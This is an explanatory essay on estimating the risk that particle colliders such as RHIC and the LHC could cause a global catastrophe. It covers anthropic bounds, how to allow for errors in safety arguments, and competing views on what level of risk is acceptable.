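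Tegmark and Bostrom list similar evidence about real catastrophes. None of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers have also seen planets pass in front of other stars, so those planets have not collapsed, and some stars are over 10 billion years old. The evidence would be biased if a collapsing planet gave off particles that destroyed the Earth. But if such a chain reaction spread more slowly than light, we should see dark, growing spheres in the sky.

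### A bound from the Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom used when the Earth formed to estimate how often catastrophes such as vacuum decay occur. If such catastrophes were frequent, few regions of space would last long enough to form planets late, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that these catastrophes are rare.

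Let τ be the average time between catastrophes at any one place. If they strike at random at a constant rate, the chance that a region survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ). Suppose a planet forms at time a after the Big Bang and observers appear on it after a further time b. The region has to survive for the whole of a + b, so the share of observers with those two times is proportional to

f(a) × g(b) × e^(−(a+b)/τ) = [f(a) × e^(−a/τ)] × [g(b) × e^(−b/τ)]

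where f(a) is the rate at which habitable planets form and g(b) describes how long observers take to evolve. Nobody knows much about g(b), but it appears only in the second bracket. Whatever it is, the formation dates that observers find follow the first bracket alone:

share of observers whose planet formed at time a ∝ f(a) × e^(−a/τ)

For example, compare planets that formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang with planets that formed 4 billion years earlier. If τ is 10 billion years, the exponential reduces the ratio of observers on the later planets to observers on the earlier ones to about two-thirds of what it would otherwise be. If τ is 1 billion years, it reduces that ratio by a factor of about 55.

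They took f(a) from a published simulation that tracked the build-up of heavy elements and the danger from supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. For each value of τ, they calculated what share of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth or later. The share is 5% if τ is 2.5 billion years, 1% at 1.6 billion and 0.1% at 1.1 billion. They therefore ruled out values below 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence, which limits the chance of a natural catastrophe of this kind to about one in a billion per year.

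To turn this into a bound for accelerators, they relied on the RHIC review, which suggested that nature would trigger these disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators. Dividing the natural bound by a thousand gives one in a trillion a year. With 8 billion people, that is at most 0.008 expected deaths a year. The bound is only as reliable as the factor of a thousand, which depends, as in the strangelet case, on which natural collisions count as equivalent.

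For vacuum decay from proton collisions, the factor is extremely cautious. If τ were 1.1 billion years, we would expect about 12 bubbles at any one place since the Big Bang. Dividing those 12 among the 10³¹ natural LHC programmes estimated above gives about 10⁻³⁰ bubbles per programme. Correcting for our survival therefore weakens the bound only about tenfold, which the number of natural collisions easily offsets.

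Tegmark and Bostrom made several approximate assumptions, including the constant rate and the history of planet formation, but expected any errors to change the result only modestly. The astrophysicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to them that the true limit for spontaneous decay should be tighter. The region from which a bubble could have reached us grows with time, so the chance of survival falls faster than a simple exponential.

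A more important restriction is that the method works only for catastrophes that can strike before a planet forms. If a process destroys only planets that already exist, the danger starts when the planet forms, and the factor that depends on *a* disappears. Assessors then have to rely on evidence from other planets and old stars. The bound also doesn't cover engineered diseases or other dangers that arise only with human technology. Kent helped find loopholes in the first version of the argument. He also posted *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) but withdrew it, promising a revision.

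A commentary on BioEd Online objected that the analysis draws conclusions about events we know nothing about from the mere fact that we exist. That is not quite fair, since the calculation also uses the Earth's age and a model of when planets form. But it does assume that we are typical observers, and a single formation date is a small sample.

### The dispute over the anthropic shadow

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave the name "anthropic shadow" to the past catastrophes that nobody could have lived to observe. They claimed that ignoring it leads people to underestimate risks when they use historical records. As an example they took a disaster with a 50% chance of happening in each period, which life has a 10% chance of surviving. In a period that life survives, the chance that a disaster happened is

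(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

Survivors should therefore find disasters in about one period out of 11 in their past, and the true rate is 5.5 times higher.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but not the conclusion. In his view, people who find disasters in one period out of 11 should estimate the chance at about 1 in 11, because long survival is evidence that disasters are rare, and this cancels the bias.

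Suppose a record covers 11 periods and contains one disaster, and that the chance of a disaster in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

| Evidence | Chance if disasters are 1 in 2 | Chance if disasters are 1 in 11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| One disaster, given that life survived | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
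| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

Someone who looks only at the second row will conclude that the record understates the danger. Thomas says that this leaves out the first row. When both rows are included, the result is the same as for someone who estimates the chance of heads after tossing a coin 11 times and getting heads once.

The dispute is over whether survivors may use the first row, since they could not have observed anything else. Thomas replies with a thought experiment about a Martian, whose planet faces no such danger, who studies the Earth's record and learns that life there survived. She could have found a dead Earth, so nobody would call her evidence biased, and she should estimate the chance at about 1 in 11. A human with the same record knows everything relevant that she does. They differ only in knowing which of the two they are, and he argues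 that this is not evidence of how often disasters happen.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can compare survivors to someone who catches only large fish because the net has wide holes, so the catch is no evidence about small fish. Thomas answers that it depends on why the holes are wide. If somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Likewise, a group of healthy centenarians provides little evidence about their diet if a researcher picked them because they were centenarians, but a lot if he picked them at random when they were young.

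Thomas's argument relies on a principle he expects to be controversial. People normally set their confidence that a coin will land heads equal to the known chance of heads, and he extends this rule to events that affect how many observers will ever exist. Some philosophers think such events need different treatment, because an observer's own existence may be more likely in a universe with many observers. Thomas's principle still seems more plausible than the alternative, under which a human and a Martian who read the same records would disagree about the Earth's volcanoes.

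Thomas makes the same criticism of a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, which estimated the natural risk of human extinction from the roughly 200,000 years that our species has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the risk is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 1 in 14,000. The three researchers worried that this record might be less informative because observers might need a long history before they could exist. Thomas found that the correction for this disappears once the calculation includes everything we know, namely that humans have survived until now and have already become observers.

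Whether survival counts as ordinary evidence makes surprisingly little difference to the estimates for vacuum decay. If it does count, the chance of lasting the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang is e^(−13.7/τ), where τ is the mean time before decay in billions of years, and we can rule out values of τ that make this chance too small.

| Confidence | Lower limit on τ from the Earth's late formation | Lower limit on τ from survival alone |
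|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.6 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

The limits differ by less than a factor of two, so an assessor loses little by using the more cautious ones and doesn't need to settle the philosophical question.

Even if Thomas is right, the Earth's survival is weak evidence about catastrophes that destroy one planet or star at a time, because it is only one case. If we treat it as ordinary evidence, 4.6 billion years of survival rules out rates above about one in 1.5 billion a year, at 95% confidence. Dar and colleagues could use a whole galaxy of stars. For a process that makes stars explode, the number of observed supernovae limits the rate to about one in 5 trillion a year for each star, which is over 3,000 times lower.

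## Allowing for mistakes in the safety argument

Every bound on the danger from colliders is reliable only if the people who derived it made no serious mistake. RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of its safety review when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the review had overlooked observer selection. Ord and colleagues used this as an example when they asked how an assessor should allow for flaws that nobody has found yet. They circulated their argument in 2008 and published it in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010.

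### What a reported probability leaves out

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure comes from the report's own argument, so it is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A reader deciding whether to go ahead needs the overall probability, which also accounts for the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen while the argument is sound or while it is unsound, and these two cases can't both occur, so their probabilities add up:

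P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one, multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar, this becomes

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X|A). With Ord and colleagues' figure of one in a thousand for each of the other two unknowns, P(not A) and P(X|not A), the formula gives

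P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had put the probability at one in a trillion or at zero, the answer would still be about one in a million. The same is true if the report gives a bound instead of an estimate.

A mistake could also have made the reported danger too high, as Ord and colleagues accept for risks in general. But a probability of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, and it can rise by much more. By the same reasoning, if a report said that disaster was almost certain, allowing for mistakes would lower the probability.

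A flaw in the argument does not make the disaster happen, just as a mistake in an engineer's proof that a bridge will stand does not make the bridge fall. P(X|not A) is roughly the probability that a sensible person would have given to the disaster without seeing the argument. Most of the dispute about the formula is over that number.

### Calculation, model and theory

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth starts with a theory of gravity. She then builds a model from the asteroid's measured position, speed and mass, and decides which other planets to include. Finally, she calculates the path. The theory and the model only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. The argument is sound if all three parts hold:

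P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. P(C) is unconditional because calculations can be correct even when the model is bad.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because software from the contractor Lockheed Martin used imperial units where NASA's own software required metric ones. To estimate how often people make such mistakes in calculations, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff do simple arithmetic with lives at stake. In a typical study, about 5% of drug administrations involved an error, and between 15% and 40% of the errors were wrong doses, so 1–2% of all doses were wrong. People who assess catastrophic risks probably make fewer mistakes, but Ord and colleagues doubt that their error rate is many powers of ten lower. They settled on an estimate of about one mistake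 in a thousand simple calculations.

Their example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The usual explanation, also given in Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, is that the designers misjudged the lithium in the fuel. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. More than half of Bravo's lithium was lithium-7, which the designers supposedly expected to contribute little. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into tritium, helium and a slower neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6. Ord and colleagues wrote that lithium-7 supplied most of the explosion's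 energy.

Bates and Chadwick (2024) argue in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this explanation is wrong. Physicists did know little about the reaction at the time. A paper published on the day of the test gave a rate about seven times too low, though it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. But when scientists at Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, they found that lithium-7 added little to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. Bravo still shows that experts can be badly wrong when the stakes are high, but nobody knows whether the error was in their model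 or their calculation.

For a failed theory, Ord and colleagues chose the physicist Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth. Kelvin supposed that the Earth had started at about 3,900°C throughout and had cooled from the surface by conduction. As the cool outer layer thickens, the temperature rises more gently with depth, so the age is proportional to

(initial temperature / rise in temperature per kilometre)²

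Measured underground temperatures rose by an average of about 36°C per kilometre of depth. Allowing for uncertainty, Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 24 and 400 million years old, and he later favoured about 20 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

Kelvin got the Earth's age wrong mainly because he assumed that heat moves through the Earth only by conduction. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that if hot fluid circulates under a solid crust 50 kilometres thick, the measurements Kelvin used fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Ord and colleagues instead blame Kelvin's ignorance of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. But *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007) shows that radioactive heat from deep down would hardly have changed his answer, because in 100 million years conduction can draw heat only from the outer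 100 kilometres. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, agrees that the assumption about conduction was the primary error.

By Ord and colleagues' own definitions, Kelvin's model of the Earth failed, but his theory of heat was fine. His estimate for the Sun is a better example of a failed theory. He calculated that energy from gravity could have kept the Sun shining for no more than 100 million years, and nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion.

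### How often arguments fail

To estimate how often published arguments have serious flaws, Ord and colleagues used retractions, the formal withdrawal of papers by journals. They cite a 2007 study that found about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers in a medical database. The study's statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues therefore considered 1 in 1,000 an optimistic figure for P(not A), the probability that an argument is unsound, especially since many flawed papers are never retracted.

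Retractions have become more common since then. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 14,717 among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022, or 6 per 10,000. It is unclear how many of these were due to honest mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a study that attributed 62% of retractions to unintentional error. *Misconduct Policies in High-Impact Biomedical Journals* describes a 2012 review of 2,047 retracted papers that attributed only 21.3% to error and 67.4% to misconduct. The reviewers had also read news stories and official investigations, which led them to reclassify 158 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Majority of retractions are due to misconduct* (2012). Fraud in medical research is weak evidence of how often physicists make honest mistakes.

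Safety studies also get more checking than ordinary papers. A reader objected in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) that Ord and colleagues had taken an error rate for arguments nobody had yet scrutinised and applied it to arguments that many physicists had already checked.

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) gives better evidence about physics. It compares 8,469 measurements of 864 quantities in particle physics, each measured at least five times. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty about 6 times in 10 million. They differed by that much 2.4% of the time, about 40,000 times as often.

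This matters most when a safety margin is small compared with the possible errors. The 1946 calculation on igniting the atmosphere gave a safety factor of 1.6. If errors followed a bell curve with a typical error of 10%, the chance that the true factor was below 1 would be less than one in a million. If errors were instead spread like the differences Bailey found, the chance would be around one in a hundred.

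Long arguments also have more places to go wrong. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' strangelet paper. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. Dar and colleagues' bound on the risk was 2 in a billion for each year of running RHIC, more than a million times smaller. With the rate of one in a thousand that Ord and colleagues suggest for simple calculations, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 3%.

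However, many errors don't change the conclusion. Dar and colleagues misstated how long RHIC could safely run, but their bound was unaffected. For vacuum decay, correcting for observer selection weakens the bound from cosmic rays only about tenfold. An assessor may count every error as a flaw, or only those that invalidate the case for safety, but has to use the same definition in both parts of the formula. Counting every error raises P(not A) and lowers P(X|not A), because an error that changes a bound by a factor of two barely makes disaster more likely.

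### Applying the formula to the LHC

Ord and colleagues avoided estimating the LHC's risk directly. They asked instead what the two unknown probabilities would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Since P(X) can't be smaller than its second term,

P(X) ≥ P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The world had about 6.5 billion people at the time. If *l* is the largest acceptable number of expected deaths, a limit that somebody has to choose on other grounds, then 6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) must be no more than *l*, and so

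P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *l*

For illustration, they set *l* at 1,000, which makes the right-hand side 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. They then supposed that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as the LHC's has a serious error, a more generous figure than the retraction data had suggested. Dividing by 10⁻⁴ gives

P(X|not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻³

The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed must therefore be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought this too bold to assume without a substantive argument. They concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final assessment, and asked for a further study by a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics.

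The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on a number that nobody has an agreed way to set.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Risk from a flaw, if 1 argument in 10,000 is flawed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 65,000 |
| 0.15% | 1.5 in 10 million | about 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.65 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.00065 |

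If P(X|not A) is one in a million, the LHC passes even if its safety argument has a 15% chance of being flawed, because the expected deaths are still below 1,000. In the earlier example, using one in a million instead of one in a thousand means that allowing for flaws raises the reported probability only from one in a billion to two in a billion.

According to a correction to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Ord put the overall chance of disaster from switching on the LHC between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. If one argument in a thousand is flawed, this corresponds to a 0.1% to 10% chance of disaster given a flaw.

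Those figures seem too high for the dangers physicists examined. If the cosmic-ray argument about strangelets failed, a disaster would still require several unlikely conditions, such as a negatively charged strangelet. An assessor can use these conditions to make a rough estimate of P(X|not A), provided that the flaw in the argument doesn't also affect the reasons for thinking them unlikely. A mistake in basic physics might undermine several of those reasons at once, leaving little basis for an estimate.

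In *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), Anders Sandberg, one of Ord's co-authors, compared this problem to drawing balls from an urn. Anyone can work out the chance of drawing a white ball from ten white and ten black ones. But if a demon secretly changes the contents, the urn might contain red balls, or frogs, and nobody can even list the possible outcomes. Sandberg thought people would in practice have to manage as best they could, with some caution, relying mostly on past experience.

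### Objections and replies

Critics object that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and any proof might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

A reader of Schneier on Security tried to defeat this reply by inventing a mechanism. He proposed that all matter would be more stable as pencil, and that a "pencilet" hitting the ground fast enough would convert the universe. He gave physicists a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong to reject this, and pencilets a 1 in 10 chance of being real if they were. The result is a risk of 1 in 100,000, which he said meant millions of expected deaths. (With 6 billion people it is 60,000, so he made a calculation error of his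 own.)

The joke is right that people can put any number into the formula, but the mistake here is the 1 in 10. Nothing in physics suggests pencilets, whereas strangelets and small black holes come from theories that physicists took seriously before anyone worried about colliders. In *It is hard not to write satire* (2008), Sandberg suggests judging scenarios by this kind of prior plausibility. He admits that this leaves a large, vague set of barely possible disasters, with no rational way to tell which are safe to ignore.

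Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main black-hole study, raised a similar objection when Ord presented the argument at an Oxford conference in July 2008. Reason quotes him as saying, "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord replied that it should apply only to experiments that threaten human survival, because people can repair the damage from other experiments. When Reason's correspondent asked Ord for another experiment that threatened human survival, he could not name one. Ord's reply doesn't explain why the figure for an average paper should apply to the LHC.

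The correspondent was not persuaded, because trillions of similar collisions have happened in the universe without disaster. That is good evidence, but it is also the argument whose soundness is in question, so to rely on it he would have to show that it is unusually unlikely to be flawed. He could make a strong case for proton collisions and vacuum decay, since the reasoning is short and the speed of the debris does not matter, but it would be harder for strangelets.

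Ord and colleagues' argument might itself contain a mistake, as they acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their example, the probability would then be

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is still a hundred times the reported figure, so even strong doubt about the method reduces the adjustment only tenfold. That answers a general suspicion that the method is wrong, but not the objection of someone who accepts the method and puts P(X|not A) at one in a million, because their adjustment was small to begin with.

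Their mistakes about Bravo and Kelvin do not affect the formula, which follows from the rules of probability. If anything, the mistakes support the general point, because three careful researchers writing about error repeated two well-known but wrong explanations, one of which also appears in internal Los Alamos documents.

### Reducing the doubt

An assessor can reduce P(not A) by adding arguments that would fail for different reasons, as Giddings and Mangano did for black holes. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

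Sandberg applied this to a fear that the liquid helium cooling the LHC's magnets might explode. He counted about seven independent arguments against it in a paper by the physicists Malcolm Fairbairn and Bob McElrath. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that all seven fail is 10⁻²¹. If each has a one in a hundred chance, it is 10⁻¹⁴.

Such tiny figures are only as good as the assumption of independence. If s is the chance of a single mistake that would ruin every argument together, and each of n arguments also has a separate chance f of failing, then

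chance that all fail ≈ s + fⁿ

If there are seven arguments, f is one in a thousand, and s is one in a million, the result is about one in a million, and an eighth argument would barely change it. An assessor with several arguments should therefore look for what they have in common, such as a shared theory or set of measurements.

Kelvin's work shows that agreement between estimates can be misleading. He calculated the ages of the Earth and the Sun in different ways and got roughly matching results, which probably made him more confident in both, but both were far too low. Bailey adds that physicists can never change all their equipment, methods, theories and people between checks. At LEP, an earlier CERN collider, researchers measured the mass of a particle for five years before discovering that electric current leaking from nearby railway lines was disturbing the magnets. Repeating the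 measurement under the same conditions would not have revealed this.

Ord and colleagues consider replication, in which other people redo the work independently, the most effective remedy for many errors. It is particularly good at catching slips in calculation. Teams that write their own programs are also less likely to share a programming mistake, which is why Bates and Chadwick wanted a check from Livermore. However, replication will not reveal an error in a theory that both teams start from.

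Ord and colleagues also recommend checking a method's predictions about smaller, more common disasters against the historical record. This could work for asteroids, since small ones hit the Earth far more often than large ones. It offers little help with strangelets or vacuum decay, because neither has a smaller, more common version to check predictions against.

Their last proposal, which they credit to the physicist Francesco Calogero, is to divide the assessors into two teams. A blue team tries to assess the danger objectively, while a red team of devil's advocates tries to show that it is real. The teams then criticise each other's work over several rounds and revise their models and estimates. This is meant to counter researchers' tendency to arrive at the answer they expect or want.

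Perry's experience is a good argument for making such criticism somebody's job. He found the flaw in Kelvin's reasoning in 1894 but was reluctant to embarrass a man he revered, so he first wrote to him privately, and Kelvin dismissed his objection. Perry published it in *Nature* the next year, then moved on to other subjects, and most geologists later credited radioactivity with overturning Kelvin's estimate. A red team would have had a duty to keep raising the objection, and the blue team would have had to answer it.

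## Deciding how small a risk is acceptable

Ord and colleagues tested the LHC against a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, a number they picked only for illustration. Someone still has to choose a real limit. In 2003 Kent wrote that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be to justify an experiment. He tried to work out an answer from the risks people accept or refuse in other fields.

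### An experiment certain to kill 120 people

Kent multiplied RHIC's risk bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion. Dar and colleagues' supernova bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years allows up to 120 expected deaths. A weaker bound of 1 in 100,000, which Jaffe and colleagues derived from the Moon's survival, allows up to 60,000. (He originally doubled the weaker bound by mistake, and corrected it in 2015.)

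He asked whether RHIC would have gone ahead if it had been certain to kill 120 people, for example through radiation. He was sure politicians would have refused, and guessed that most people would set their limit below about ten deaths.

Applying this answer to the real RHIC requires assuming that killing many people is at least as bad, per person, as killing one, and that a gamble is no better than getting its average result for certain. People show this second kind of caution when they buy insurance, which on average costs them more than it pays back but protects them from ruin. Under these assumptions, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 for certain.

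If the gamble went wrong, nobody would be left to rebuild or have children, so it is hard to see why each death it caused should count for less than an ordinary one. Some people might still prefer the gamble because it would almost certainly kill nobody.

Alvaro De Rujula, who co-wrote the supernova paper and led CERN's safety panel, rejected the whole approach. Kent quotes him as calling it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. This objection has some merit, because the result is only an upper limit and the true number may be zero.

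A small probability is easy to misjudge unless it is multiplied by the number of people who would die. An American's yearly chance of being killed by a shark is also roughly 2 in 100 million, and few people worry about it, but that is a risk to one person. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", though that bound allows 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and refined their calculation, which lowered the bound tenfold.

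Kent later guessed how they had come to write it. If disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would have had practically no chance of surviving, so its survival seems very reassuring. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

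### Three limits and what they assume

Kent's first limit requires less than one expected death. For a population of 6 billion, that means a probability of catastrophe below about 1.6 in 10 billion, and he argued that a risk is negligible only if it is well below that. Dar and colleagues' bound is more than a hundred times higher than this limit. The strongest bound from the Moon, 2 in 100 billion, allows 0.12 expected deaths, so it is low enough only if people regard a one in eight chance of killing somebody as negligible.

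He based a stricter limit on British policy for nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required that the risk of serious harm to health from a disposal site stay below 1 in 100,000 a year, and that operators keep looking for ways to reduce it until it was below 1 in a million. It also set a separate limit of 1 in a million a year for unlikely natural events that could cause serious harm. These figures apply to the people most at risk, usually between a few and a few hundred. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five of them, and scaled the limit to the whole world:

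10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, makes a similar comparison with American practice. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act on a one in a million chance of killing a single person. Scaling this threshold up in the same way gives a limit of around 10⁻¹⁶.

This scaling is the most disputable step. A limit for the people most at risk from a waste site may be meant to protect each of them individually. On that reading, a 1 in a million yearly chance of human extinction would be acceptable, because it would expose each person on Earth to exactly the risk that the policy permits. Kent assumes that total expected deaths are what matters, which makes the limit a billion times stricter. His reading seems better, since a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction means 6,000 expected deaths a year.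 But the British policy was not written for extinction, and Kent inferred the figure of 10⁻¹⁵ from it.

His strictest limit also counts future lives. He supposed that about 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for the billion years it has left:

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

This is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. If humanity could expect only another million years, 10¹⁴ lives would be at stake and the limit would be 10⁻¹⁹ a year.

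| Premise added | Limit on the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The experiment must cause well under one expected death | well under 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in total |
| It must be as safe, in expected deaths, as British nuclear waste | well under 10⁻¹⁵ a year |
| 10¹⁷ future lives count as much as present ones | well under 10⁻²² a year |

Kent supports counting future lives by noting that the British policy gives future people at least as much protection as people alive now. The policy offers only limited support, because it protects people who will exist, whereas extinction would prevent people from existing. Kent admits that it is unclear who bears that loss. He suggests asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. The immediate deaths are nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must place a high value on the future. He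 does not know which answer most people would give.

### Weighing the benefits of science

These limits don't account for the experiment's possible benefits, a criticism Kent accepts as partly fair. RHIC might, for instance, have led to a discovery that saved a vast number of lives. The chance of that is tiny, but not necessarily small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. Kent replies that RHIC's defenders had claimed the risk was negligible, and that benefits can justify taking a risk without making it negligible.

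Practical Ethics' *Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*, written by Anders Sandberg before the LHC started, calculates how large the benefits would have to be. Suppose the experiment kills everyone with probability p and otherwise makes every life X times as good. The average result is better than doing nothing if

(1 − p) × X > 1

If the probability of catastrophe, p, is one in a billion, lives need to improve by only about a billionth, like adding two and a half seconds to an 80-year life. Sandberg thought particle physics had easily achieved that, since the World Wide Web began at CERN. The number of people cancels out, so counting future generations makes no difference if they benefit equally.

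For a risk of 2 in 100 million, the required benefit is about 50 seconds per person. Across 6 billion people, that is about 9,600 years, or 120 lifetimes of 80 years, which matches Kent's 120 deaths. The two approaches use the same arithmetic but differ on whether many tiny benefits can make up for deaths.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the same formula would approve a 50% chance of extinction if success more than doubled the value of everything. Another doubted that the benefits would last. If only people alive now benefited while 10¹⁷ lives were at stake, each person alive now would have to gain about 1% of a lifetime, or ten months, to justify a one in a billion risk. Sandberg answered that knowledge of fundamental physics may not lose its value, just as Pythagoras's theorem has not.

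Others objected that the real choice was between running the LHC now and running it after more study. This seems the best objection, because a delay of a few years would lose only a small part of the benefits. Kent also thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have strengthened the bounds on RHIC's risk considerably.

### Posner's cost-benefit analysis of RHIC

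Richard Posner, a US appeals judge, assigned the risk a dollar value in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) sets out and criticises his figures. Posner valued RHIC's benefits at $250 million a year for ten years. He discounted future years at 3% and subtracted the collider's cost of $1.7 billion, which left a net benefit of about $400 million.

He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, counting 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at $50,000 each. He took the probability as 1 in 10 million a year, which lies between the two safety teams' bounds. The expected cost of the risk was therefore $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting, which turned the net benefit into a loss of $100 million.

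Small changes to these inputs reverse the result. The first three rows below use Parson's risk costs, and the others multiply them by 100 to reflect a more usual value of life.

| Probability of disaster per year | Value of one life | Cost of the risk | Net value of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $50,000 | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 500 million (supernova bound) | $50,000 | $10 million | +$390 million |
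| 1 in 500 billion (strongest Moon bound) | $50,000 | $10,000 | +$400 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $5 million | $50 billion | about −$50 billion |
| 1 in 500 million | $5 million | $1 billion | −$600 million |

Posner used the low value of life only for risks below one in a million, arguing that people tend to ignore such risks. Parson rejects this, partly because people often overestimate small risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded. Posner's adjustment also counts the smallness of the risk twice. Someone who would pay $5 to avoid a one in a million chance of death should already pay only 5 cents to avoid a one in 100 million chance. The adjustment cuts that to a twentieth of a cent.

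Posner also counted only one future life for each person alive, while Kent counted ten million. Kent's number would make the cost of extinction about 5 million times larger, and RHIC would then be a bad investment even at the risk allowed by the strongest Moon bound.

The benefits are equally uncertain. If they were slightly under $200 million a year, RHIC would cost more than it was worth even if it carried no risk, and Posner suspected that they might be close to zero. Parson concludes that calculations like this are unlikely to settle the matter, because people disagree about whether society should put prudence or the pursuit of knowledge first. That seems right for RHIC, although the calculation shows which inputs people need to argue about.

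### Comparison with asteroids

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven considered an "asteroid test", which judges collider risks against natural ones. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Such an impact might not kill everyone, so Kent puts the natural risk of extinction from asteroids at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. An experiment passes the test if it adds less than about 10⁻⁹ a year. Dar and colleagues' bound, spread over ten years, is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which is about twice the limit. A bound of 1 in 100,000 over the same period is about a thousand times the limit.

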